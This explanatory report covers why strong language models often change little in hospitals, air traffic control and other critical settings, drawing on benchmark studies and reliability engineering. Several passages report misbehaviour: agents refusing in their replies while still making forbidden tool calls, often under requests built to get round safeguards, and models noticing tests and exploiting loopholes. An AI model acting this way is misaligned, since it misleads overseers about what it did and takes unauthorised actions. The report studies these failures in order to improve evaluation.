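# Why capable language models often have little effect in safety- and mission-critical systems

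## What lies between a capable model and a practical effect?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Current models also read images, write software and operate other programs. Hospitals, infrastructure operators and armed forces have tried such models. Models with excellent test results have often made less difference there than the results suggested, and many of the reasons lie outside the model.

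### Models, tests and critical systems

A model's capability is what it can do when it has a task and the information the task needs. Much of what people know about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. OSWorld, for example, measures how many computer tasks a model completes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with data to March 2026, puts the best score at 66.3 per cent, up from roughly 12 per cent and within 6 points of human performance.

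By late 2026 the strongest models work for long stretches as agents, carrying out many steps with little human help. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, improved on its June predecessor in coding and multi-step knowledge work. Newer models have followed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 leading models had matched or passed human experts on standard examinations in many professional and scientific subjects.

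Organisations usually deploy a language model inside a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools, checks and limits that make it a usable product. A hospital's scaffold might fetch a patient's blood results and the relevant page of the local drug guideline (a step called retrieval), give them to the model with the doctor's question, and block any answer that names a dose above a fixed limit. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators should test the deployed configuration, including its tools and the workflow around it, rather than the base model.

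Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. One example is the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. IEEE's *Safety Critical* explains that because the consequences of failure are so severe, engineers must meet special requirements for how they develop and verify these systems, and for the evidence of reliability they produce before deployment.

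A mission-critical system is one whose failure stops an organisation from doing its essential work. If a spacecraft's navigation system fails, the space agency may lose the mission even though nobody is harmed. The American standards body NIST defines the term more narrowly in *mission critical*, to cover national security systems and systems holding information whose loss, misuse or alteration would have a debilitating impact on an agency's mission. Some systems, such as the controls of an electricity grid, are both safety-critical and mission-critical.

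The evidence a model needs depends more on the function it performs than on where it is used. A hospital may use one model to draft appointment letters and another to set the rate of an insulin pump, but only the pump model needs the evidence that engineers demand of safety-critical equipment.

### The chain from ability to effect

The deployed effect of a model is the difference between real outcomes with the model and what they would have been without it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly defines the utility of an AI system as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal, measured against either their ability before using the system or their unaided ability at the same time. In a critical system, the change of interest is usually further downstream, such as whether a patient recovers or a turbine keeps running.

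Medical researchers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they asked whether new diagnostic tests helped patients. According to *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012), a test improves patients' health only if it identifies the right patients, the result changes what doctors do, and the changed treatment works. Changing doctors' decisions is therefore necessary but not sufficient for better outcomes.

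Benefit can be lost at any point along this path. Staub and colleagues cite a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident in their diagnoses but did not change their treatment plans. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, states more generally that a test with excellent discrimination may have little value if the doctor would act the same way whatever the result. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that even a test that is 99 per cent accurate may not help if no effective treatment exists.

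A language model that gives advice is in much the same position as a diagnostic test, since it supplies information and somebody else produces the result. (An agent that acts on its own skips the adviser's step, though it still needs the right information and an outcome that can respond.) For an advisory model to change an outcome in a given case, five things have to be true:

- C: the deployed version, model and scaffold together, can do the task.
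- I: it receives the information that the case requires.
- R: its answer reaches someone who acts on it.
- D: the act differs from what that person would have done anyway.
- O: the outcome responds to the different act.

The probability that all five hold is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(effect) = P(C) × P(I | C) × P(R | C, I) × P(D | C, I, R) × P(O | C, I, R, D)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, P(R | C, I) is the share of cases in which someone acts on the answer, among cases where the software could do the task and had the information.

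A hypothetical hospital installs a model to warn doctors when a drug is harming a patient's kidneys. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, the deployed version can recognise the problem in 95 per cent of cases. The record holds the necessary blood results in 80 per cent of those, and a doctor reads the warning and acts on it in 70 per cent of the remainder. Half the time, the doctor would have changed the drug anyway. When the warning does change the decision, one patient in ten fares better, because most would have recovered either way. The model therefore improves the outcome in 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0266 of cases, or about 2.7 in 100.

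| Link | Invented probability | Cases remaining out of 1,000 | Changed outcomes per 1,000 if this link alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed version can do the task | 0.95 | 950 | 28 |
| It receives the information | 0.8 | 760 | 33 |
| Someone acts on the answer | 0.7 | 532 | 38 |
| The act differs from the usual one | 0.5 | 266 | 53 |
| The outcome responds | 0.1 | 27 | 266 |

Suppose a new model never fails at the task. The first factor rises to 1, and the number of changed outcomes goes from 26.6 to 28 per thousand. The model would make no errors on a benchmark, but only one or two more patients in a thousand would benefit. Raising any link to 1 multiplies the result by one divided by the link's present value, which is about 1.05 for a link at 0.95 and 2 for a link at 0.5.

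The calculation counts only good changes, but wrong warnings also reach doctors. Suppose the software gives a wrong warning in the remaining 5 per cent of cases, that these warnings pass through the same links, and that a wrong warning differs from the doctor's own plan nine times in ten. Then about 2.5 patients per thousand would fare worse (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the net benefit would fall to about 24 per thousand. If each harm were ten times as serious as each benefit, the harms would cancel nearly all of the good, and whether the hospital should use the software at all would depend on the last few percentage points of accuracy.

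The links also affect one another. Doctors may act more often on a model that has earned their trust, and a stronger model may catch difficult cases that they miss, which would raise the share of actions that the advice changes. An improvement in ability can therefore have a larger effect than the table suggests, but only if it also improves the later links. An analyst also cannot multiply five numbers taken from unrelated studies, because how often doctors follow advice in general is a different quantity from how often they follow correct advice on well-documented cases.

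### How researchers measure an effect

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, they choose at random which patients, clinicians or whole sites get the model, and those without it form the control group. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in other respects, so a later difference between them is evidence of the model's effect. Comparing one ward before and after installation gives weaker evidence, because the season, the staff and the mix of patients may also have changed. Bengio and colleagues use the term "uplift study" for a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

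Trials often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, treatment fails for 100 in the control group and 80 in the group whose doctors have the model. The odds are 100/900 and 80/920, and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the model. The ratio is a relative measure, so it needs to be reported with the absolute figures. In this example the model group had 2 fewer failures per 100 patients, but a ratio of 0.78 could also describe 2 fewer per 10,000.

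A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with a trial's data, and a narrower interval means a more precise estimate of the effect. The usual 95 per cent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the imaginary trial, it runs from 0.58 to 1.06. That range includes 1, which would mean the model had no effect, as well as values that would mean a large benefit. "No significant difference" often describes a result this uncertain. With ten times as many patients and the same failure rates, the interval would shrink to between 0.71 and 0.86 and exclude 1. Since a long chain tends to produce effects of a few cases in a hundred or fewer, a trial with a few hundred patients will often miss a real effect.

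The choice of measure in a trial matters as much as the trial's size. Process measures record how people did the work, such as the quality of a clinical note, while outcome measures record whether the work achieved its purpose, such as the patient's recovery. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that a model improved clinicians' notes in Kenyan clinics without significantly reducing treatment failure. Process measures are attractive because they capture early effects and can show a change in smaller samples, but they can stand in for outcome measures only where improving the process also improves the outcome.

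Even a sound trial's results may not hold outside the places where it ran. Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, discuss a trial of testing for respiratory viruses in emergency departments. Antibiotic prescribing fell by about 10 per cent overall, but under the same protocol some centres cut it substantially, others did not change and some prescribed more. They conclude that a randomised trial can suggest that a test can improve care, but does not settle whether it will do so everywhere. One of the three works for a test manufacturer, which has an interest in playing down disappointing trials, but the variation between centres is a reason to be equally careful about successful ones.

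### Three different gaps

People speak of "the gap" between what AI can do and what it achieves, and they may mean any of three problems.

Test scores sometimes overstate how well a model performs in use. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Mondal and Bhardwaj find this pattern in 28 documented deployments across education, healthcare, software and law. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system, an older kind of predictive model rather than a language model, missed 67 per cent of cases despite strong internal validation. The cases support an argument about evaluation and are not a random sample, so they show that such failures occur in many fields but give little indication of how common they are.

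Another problem is that an operator may not be allowed to rely on a system even if it works. Software that answers correctly 99 times in 100 is good enough to help with drafting but not to shut down a reactor. For safety equipment of this kind, engineers set a limit on the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when needed, and they want evidence that the system meets it. Drawing on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing techniques could lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. A particular model might already be reliable enough, but if nobody can demonstrate this, the operator of a critical plant can do little more with it than with an unreliable one.

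Staff can use a system every day without it changing any outcome, even if its benchmark score is accurate and it is reliable enough. The effect is lost near the end of the chain, because people would have done the same thing anyway or because the outcome does not respond to what they do differently. Claeys and colleagues give the example of a test meant to help doctors avoid unnecessary antibiotics. A study of the test finds no effect at a hospital whose doctors already avoid them.

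These problems need different remedies. More realistic tests help when test scores overstate a model's ability. An operator who is not allowed to rely on a model needs evidence about rare failures, or a design that stays safe when the model is wrong. If using the model does not change outcomes, the remedy may be a new workflow or a different task. If a hospital complains that outcomes have not changed and the developer responds by raising the model's benchmark score, the developer is probably addressing the wrong problem.

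### The price of caution and the human comparison

Organizations deliberately give up some of a model's practical effect for safety. A hospital may require a pharmacist to approve every dose that a model proposes. This slows the work, and some correct proposals will arrive too late to matter. If a correct proposal saves ten minutes and a wrong one can kill, the hospital can reasonably delay thousands of correct proposals to stop a single wrong one. Developers make similar trade-offs. Axios reports that Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.1, the more restricted companion of Fable 5.1, to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A small effect under rules like these may mean that the rules are working as intended.

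Caution can also harm the people whom the model would have helped. Weighing that harm requires comparing the model with current human practice, which is imperfect too. Clinicians get tired, overlook results and depart from recommendations. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Adherence to Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a systematic review, cites a median of 36 per cent for self-reported adherence to guideline recommendations. Departing from a guideline is sometimes right for a particular patient, so the figure does not give an error rate, but it suggests how far ordinary practice can be from the written standard. If current practice errs in 15 per cent of cases, a model that errs in 5 per cent is a good substitute, provided its errors are no more dangerous.

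The fair comparison for a model is with medical practice as a whole, including the colleagues, checklists and alarms that catch an individual's mistakes, rather than with one doctor taking an exam alone. Even when error rates are similar, the risks can differ, because one model installed in two hundred hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them on the same day, which two hundred doctors seldom do.

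## What do benchmarks leave out of critical work?

Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence that a model can do a task. The typical score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, which is a reasonable way to compare models on those questions. But the operator of a critical system needs to know more, because some wrong answers do far more damage than others. A model can also answer a question correctly but fail to mention a more urgent danger, or refuse a request in words while carrying it out with its tools. Researchers have now measured several of the things this score leaves out, most of them in 2026.

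### Exam knowledge and clinical practice

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks from a search that ended in August 2025. Twenty-one tested knowledge, 15 came closer to practice, for example through simulated conversations with patients, and three combined the two. Leading models scored 84 to 90 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, but 45 to 69 per cent on the practice-based benchmarks and 40 to 50 per cent on tasks that assessed safety.

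The comparison is rough because Gong and colleagues took each score as published, and the benchmarks differ in scoring rules and difficulty as well as in how close they are to practice. A score of 46 per cent on a set of hard diagnostic cases means little without doctors' scores on the same cases. The models are also more than a year old, and current ones probably do better on both kinds of test.

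The review cites a cleaner comparison, in which the task stayed the same and only the presentation changed. Diagnostic accuracy was 82 per cent when models read a written case summary and 62.7 per cent when the facts emerged over a conversation with the patient. Whoever writes an exam question has already found the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. In a clinic somebody has to do that work, so an exam score doesn't test the second link in the chain, which is that the model receives the information the case requires.

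Another weakness of exam questions is that many are on the internet with their answers. If they enter a model's training data, which is called contamination, the score partly measures memory. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has the answer key during the exam. Test designers respond by keeping questions private or replacing them regularly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources.

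Contamination does not always inflate scores by much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes some questions from its test of factual knowledge and keeps others private. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, across 86 models in October 2026, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Exams that have been online for years may well be worse affected.

### How much each error matters

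A percentage of correct answers gives every error the same weight. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in air traffic control. Eight models had to extract the aircraft, the action, and any values and conditions from 500 transcripts of controllers' short spoken instructions to pilots. The standard score for such tasks, F1, combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items that the model found. It gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong radio frequency.

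Chang and colleagues added a score that depends on consequences. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to lose each type of information, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights. An altitude, a runway or the callsign that identifies the aircraft has a weight of 1. A condition on when to act has 0.5, a radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the next controller 0.2. If the model has identified the action correctly, the formula for that action reduces to:

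score = 0.00001^(weight of missed items ÷ weight of all items)

A model that misses nothing scores 1, because the exponent is zero. The score falls steeply as the weight of what it misses grows, so several minor successes cannot make up for one serious miss.

Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to descend to flight level 240, about 24,000 feet, after passing a point called RIVER. The model records flight level 250 and gets everything else right. The callsign and altitude each have a weight of 1 and the condition has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2.5. A weighted average would give 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. The consequence score raises 0.00001 to the power of the missing share, which is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4, and gives 0.01. The low score is reasonable because the recorded altitude is wrong by a thousand feet, and controllers normally keep aircraft at that height only a thousand feet apart vertically.

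GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models without extra help, scored 0.737 on F1, the standard measure, and 0.541 on the consequence score. It recovered every required item in 44 per cent of instructions. The consequence formula gives almost any imperfect model a lower score, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much F1 overstates reliability. Controllers also rated how acceptable 200 of the outputs were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the consequence score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44), which is better evidence for the consequence score.

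Much of GPT-5.4's shortfall came from dropping the conditions attached to an action. When Chang and colleagues required only the core items of each action, its consequence score rose to 0.737. The model usually got the altitude or runway right and more often dropped a phrase such as "after passing RIVER". The fault is therefore narrower than it appears from the headline figures, but it is still serious, because a pilot who climbs before passing RIVER may climb into other traffic.

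In a second task, models judged how dangerous the errors were in 1,000 readbacks, the replies in which pilots repeat an instruction. The researchers had planted errors in 700 of them. An operator choosing between two of the weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus, could not have predicted from their consequence scores on the first task how differently they would do on the second. Those scores were almost identical (0.338 and 0.343), but on the second task GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46 per cent of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5 per cent.

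### Dangers outside the question

Benchmarks also tend to grade only the answer to the question asked, but in critical work the most important fact may be one that nobody asked about. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. Shin then made an ordinary request for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and repeated the comparison with three larger models on 24 of the scenarios.

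| Model | Scenarios | Reported the second finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 24, of which 9 gave usable pairs | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | at most 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | at least 83% |

The first four models completed the work-up in 91 per cent of cases, so they would have scored well on a benchmark about nodules. Greater ability did not reliably help, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Even when Shin explicitly forbade it to mention anything else, it still reported the danger in 96 per cent of cases.

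In a stricter version of the test, Shin told the models to report the nodule and nothing else, and the first four never mentioned the danger. It is fair to say that they were only following instructions. That defence is less convincing for the ordinary request, since a doctor who asks about a nodule would certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung. People make this error too. In an experiment Shin cites, 83 per cent of radiologists searching for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the scan.

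A second model fixed the problem in a small test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each of GPT-4o mini's reports alongside the original description and looked for omissions. GPT-4o mini had reported none of the 24 dangers on its own, but the pair reported all of them. The checker also raised three false alerts on 24 cases with no second danger. At that rate, if one scan in a hundred held a second danger, there would be about twelve false alerts for every true one, though the estimate is uncertain with so few cases. The study shows that the omission can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it would happen in a hospital, because Shin used written scenarios and had language models mark the answers.

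### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most safety benchmarks examine only what a model writes, but an agent acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as a database query. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. They sent the models requests that each field's rules forbid, along with some legitimate requests for comparison, and collected 17,420 runs in February 2026. For each run, they recorded separately whether the model refused in its final reply and whether it had attempted a forbidden call.

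All six models sometimes refused a request but made a forbidden call in the same run. With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of the runs with improper requests, and the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. An added instruction to check authorisation and privacy before acting raised these figures to between 38 and 95 per cent. Even with that instruction, the models combined a refusal with a forbidden call in 219 runs, or about 5 per cent, all of which a tester reading only the replies would have counted as safe.

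Most of the improper requests were deliberate attempts to get round the models' safeguards, so these rates do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Some models may have opened a file, recognised the problem and then declined to pass on what they had read. For confidential records, this is better than disclosure but still unauthorised access. When an agent controls equipment, declining after the call may be too late, because the call itself does the damage.

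A model can also score high on safety because it rarely uses tools. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no tools in 74 per cent of its runs. In runs where they did use a tool, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. An operator who needs an agent to use tools would therefore learn little from the 80 per cent figure.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as they did without it, but leaks of private data into their replies fell by 6 to 31 percentage points under ordinary instructions. The danger of an attempted call therefore depends on the scaffold, which is another reason to test the whole deployed configuration.

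### The same task twenty times

Many benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong and do not report how much a model's work varies when it repeats a task. Perrett and colleagues had OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 attempt the same job 20 times. The job came from a 2016 competition in which statisticians with doctorates each wrote a script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the data, so they knew the true effects and could measure the size of every error.

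Of the model's 20 scripts, eight did about as well as the middle-ranked human entries, four did worse, five made extreme errors and three did not run. Perrett and colleagues measured error in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome normally varies, in which an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The typical errors of the five worst scripts were about 3, 1,160, 2,570, 112 billion and 219 billion. If the pass mark were the middle-ranked human entries, the model would score 40 per cent, the same as if the other twelve scripts had been only slightly inaccurate.

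The script with a typical error of 3 is more worrying than one that crashes or gives an answer in the billions. Anyone would notice those failures, but a hurried user might accept a result that is badly wrong without being absurd.

The human entries came from specialists who chose to compete and had every reason to check their work, so the comparison favors the humans. The study also covers only one task and one model. The model's eight good scripts all used an established software package, while the five extreme failures came from attempts to write a statistical method from scratch. An instruction to use the package might have prevented most of the failures. Perrett and colleagues reply that writing such an instruction takes expertise, which would then come from the person rather than the model. Their reply bears on whether models can replace statisticians, but it matters less to an operator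 who already employs some and wants to know whether a well-designed scaffold would be dependable.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model that does not know an answer can guess, or it can say that it does not know, which is called abstention. Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions in fields such as health, law and software. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, and calls the result the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort it was 59 per cent, as Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

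A leaderboard that counts only correct answers does not distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal, because both score zero. A model therefore loses no points by guessing and is sometimes right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers in Artificial Analysis' autumn figures, at 68 per cent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that about 59 per cent of its answers were correct and only 5 per cent were wrong, with refusals making up the rest.

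Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts k points. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 then scores 68 − 22k and Carbon scores 59 − 5k, so Carbon scores higher once k exceeds roughly 0.5. If a wrong answer subtracts ten points, Carbon scores 9 and Fable 5.1 scores −152.

The same reasoning determines when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is p, an answer is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). When k is zero, as on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the model should always guess. When k is ten, it should answer only if it is more than 91 per cent sure.

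General rankings do not reflect consequences like these. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10 per cent of the weight in the firm's overall index and avoidance of wrong answers 5 per cent. A hospital pharmacy would probably want very different weights.

A low hallucination rate is not enough either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The test also gives models no documents to consult, so their rates could be quite different in a system with retrieval. Developers do seem able to reduce guessing. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives a rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025. Artificial Analysis has changed the questions since then, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 88 to 4 per cent in about a year.

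### What better tests could repair

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evaluation gap partly to tests that do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. They mention that models still handle unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems badly. They also report that models distinguish tests from real use, and find loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier. Even a realistic test could therefore mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently.

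Defenders of benchmarks can reply that benchmarks are mainly meant to compare models, and often do this well. Ulurmak and Kurban describe the weaknesses of benchmarks at length but still call them indispensable. In the air traffic study, the best model and the two worst were the same on the standard and consequence scores, and only the order in between changed. The defence is weaker where the leading models have nearly equal scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely lost the ability to separate the best models. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Comparing models by how many answers they get right also doesn't help with traits that vary independently of that number, such as a tendency to guess or to underrate danger.

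Some testers have also rebuilt benchmarks around real tasks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis dropped tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming from its index. The replacements included a test of producing business documents and the test that penalises guessing. The firm now also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material fabrication. Another, for business software, grades an agent on the final state of the databases, which shows what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

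Testers can therefore fix several of these omissions with moderate effort. They can repeat each task, record tool calls and subtract points for wrong answers. Severity weights require experts in each field, but Chang and colleagues obtained theirs with a questionnaire. A better score can also guide training. When Chang and colleagues trained a small model with extra emphasis on the critical items, its consequence score reached 0.686, compared with 0.515 after ordinary training, although the model given extra emphasis also trained for longer.

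It is harder to test whether a model will warn about dangers it wasn't asked about. A test designer can include a known danger, such as a collapsed lung beside a nodule, but not one that nobody has thought of. Shin's method partly avoids this problem by comparing a model's narrow answer with its fuller answer to the same case. This shows which dangers the model left out of the narrow answer, but it can't detect those the model missed in both.

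No fixed set of questions can cover everything an operator needs to know. Failures rare enough to be tolerable in a critical system will seldom appear among a few thousand test items, and testing a model alone cannot show how people will use its answers.

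## How much testing would show that a model fails rarely enough?

A critical system may have to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. Decades before language models existed, engineers who designed reactor protection and flight controls worked out how much testing it takes to demonstrate such reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies their methods to language models and argues that the concepts carry over, although the measurements become much harder.

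### Failures per demand

A demand is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as a request to check a prescription. The operational profile gives the demands that a system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The oracle is the procedure for deciding whether the system failed on a demand, which may be a comparison with a known answer, an automatic check or an expert's review. The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, combines them:

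PFD = sum over all demands x of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the frequency of demand x in the operational profile. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that demand and 0 otherwise. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so for a model, F(x) is the probability that it fails on x. In safety engineering, F(x) counts only dangerous failures.

Since the frequencies depend on the user, one model can be reliable in one office and unreliable in the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of yes/no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2 per cent of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent. Suppose that nine in ten of one office's requests resemble the yes/no questions, and that nine in ten of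 another's resemble the multiple-choice ones. The formula gives these failure rates:

| Model | Office with mostly yes/no questions | Office with mostly multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6% | 15.4% |

The mixes are invented and both models are more than a year old, but the arithmetic is the same for any model whose ability is uneven. Real profiles are hard to obtain because, as Zhao points out, usage records are incomplete, privacy rules limit what an assessor may see, and important kinds of request may be rare.

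Most benchmarks do not follow anyone's operational profile. Their designers favour difficult questions because these expose faults, but the results do not show how often those faults would cause failures in use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

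### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers draw n demands at random from the operational profile, reset the system between them, and see no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value follows from:

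(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step replaces ln(1 − p) with −p, which is very close when p is small. After 500 answers without a failure, the testers can say only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6 per cent. A hospital that sends the model 2,000 requests a day could still see 12 failures daily. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and they need about 47,000 demands in total, with no second failure.

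When an operator decides whether to accept a system, the upper bound on its failure rate matters more than the observed rate. In Zhao's example, which uses invented numbers, a company will accept a billing assistant only if the upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. The company should not accept the assistant on this evidence, although the true rate may well be below 2.5 per cent.

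Testers can sometimes run fewer tests if they test failure-prone kinds of demand more often than those occur in real use, then weight the results to match the real frequencies. They need to know those frequencies, and the weighting cannot make up for kinds of demand they never tested.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time T without failing. The observer should give it only an even chance of running for another T without failing. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the program will run for the next 1,000 without one.

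### The targets that engineers set

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level is a range of PFD for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously. The table also shows how much failure-free testing is needed, under the 3/n rule, to show that a system is within the upper limit of each range.

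| Level | PFD | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

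A system needs more than a failure-free test to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL), because the standard also prescribes how engineers must develop it. The failure limits apply to the whole safety function, including its sensors and valves, so the software may be allowed only part of each limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

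The testing needed for the demand column is achievable. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) considers it feasible to measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000 by random testing that matches real use, and notes that engineers have assessed a reactor protection system this way. A language model can produce 30,000 answers with little effort, but if an expert needs two minutes to judge each one, the judging takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. A hospital group or a utility could pay for that if the function were important enough.

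### Where testing runs out

Some targets are far stricter. Rushby explains where the best-known one comes from. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If ten subsystems each have ten failures that could cause a catastrophe, and the designers want to expect no catastrophes in the fleet's lifetime, each of these 100 failures can occur no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

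In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and a sound estimate requires more than one failure.

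Repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward would still take too much testing. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs and found that, even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each repair improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

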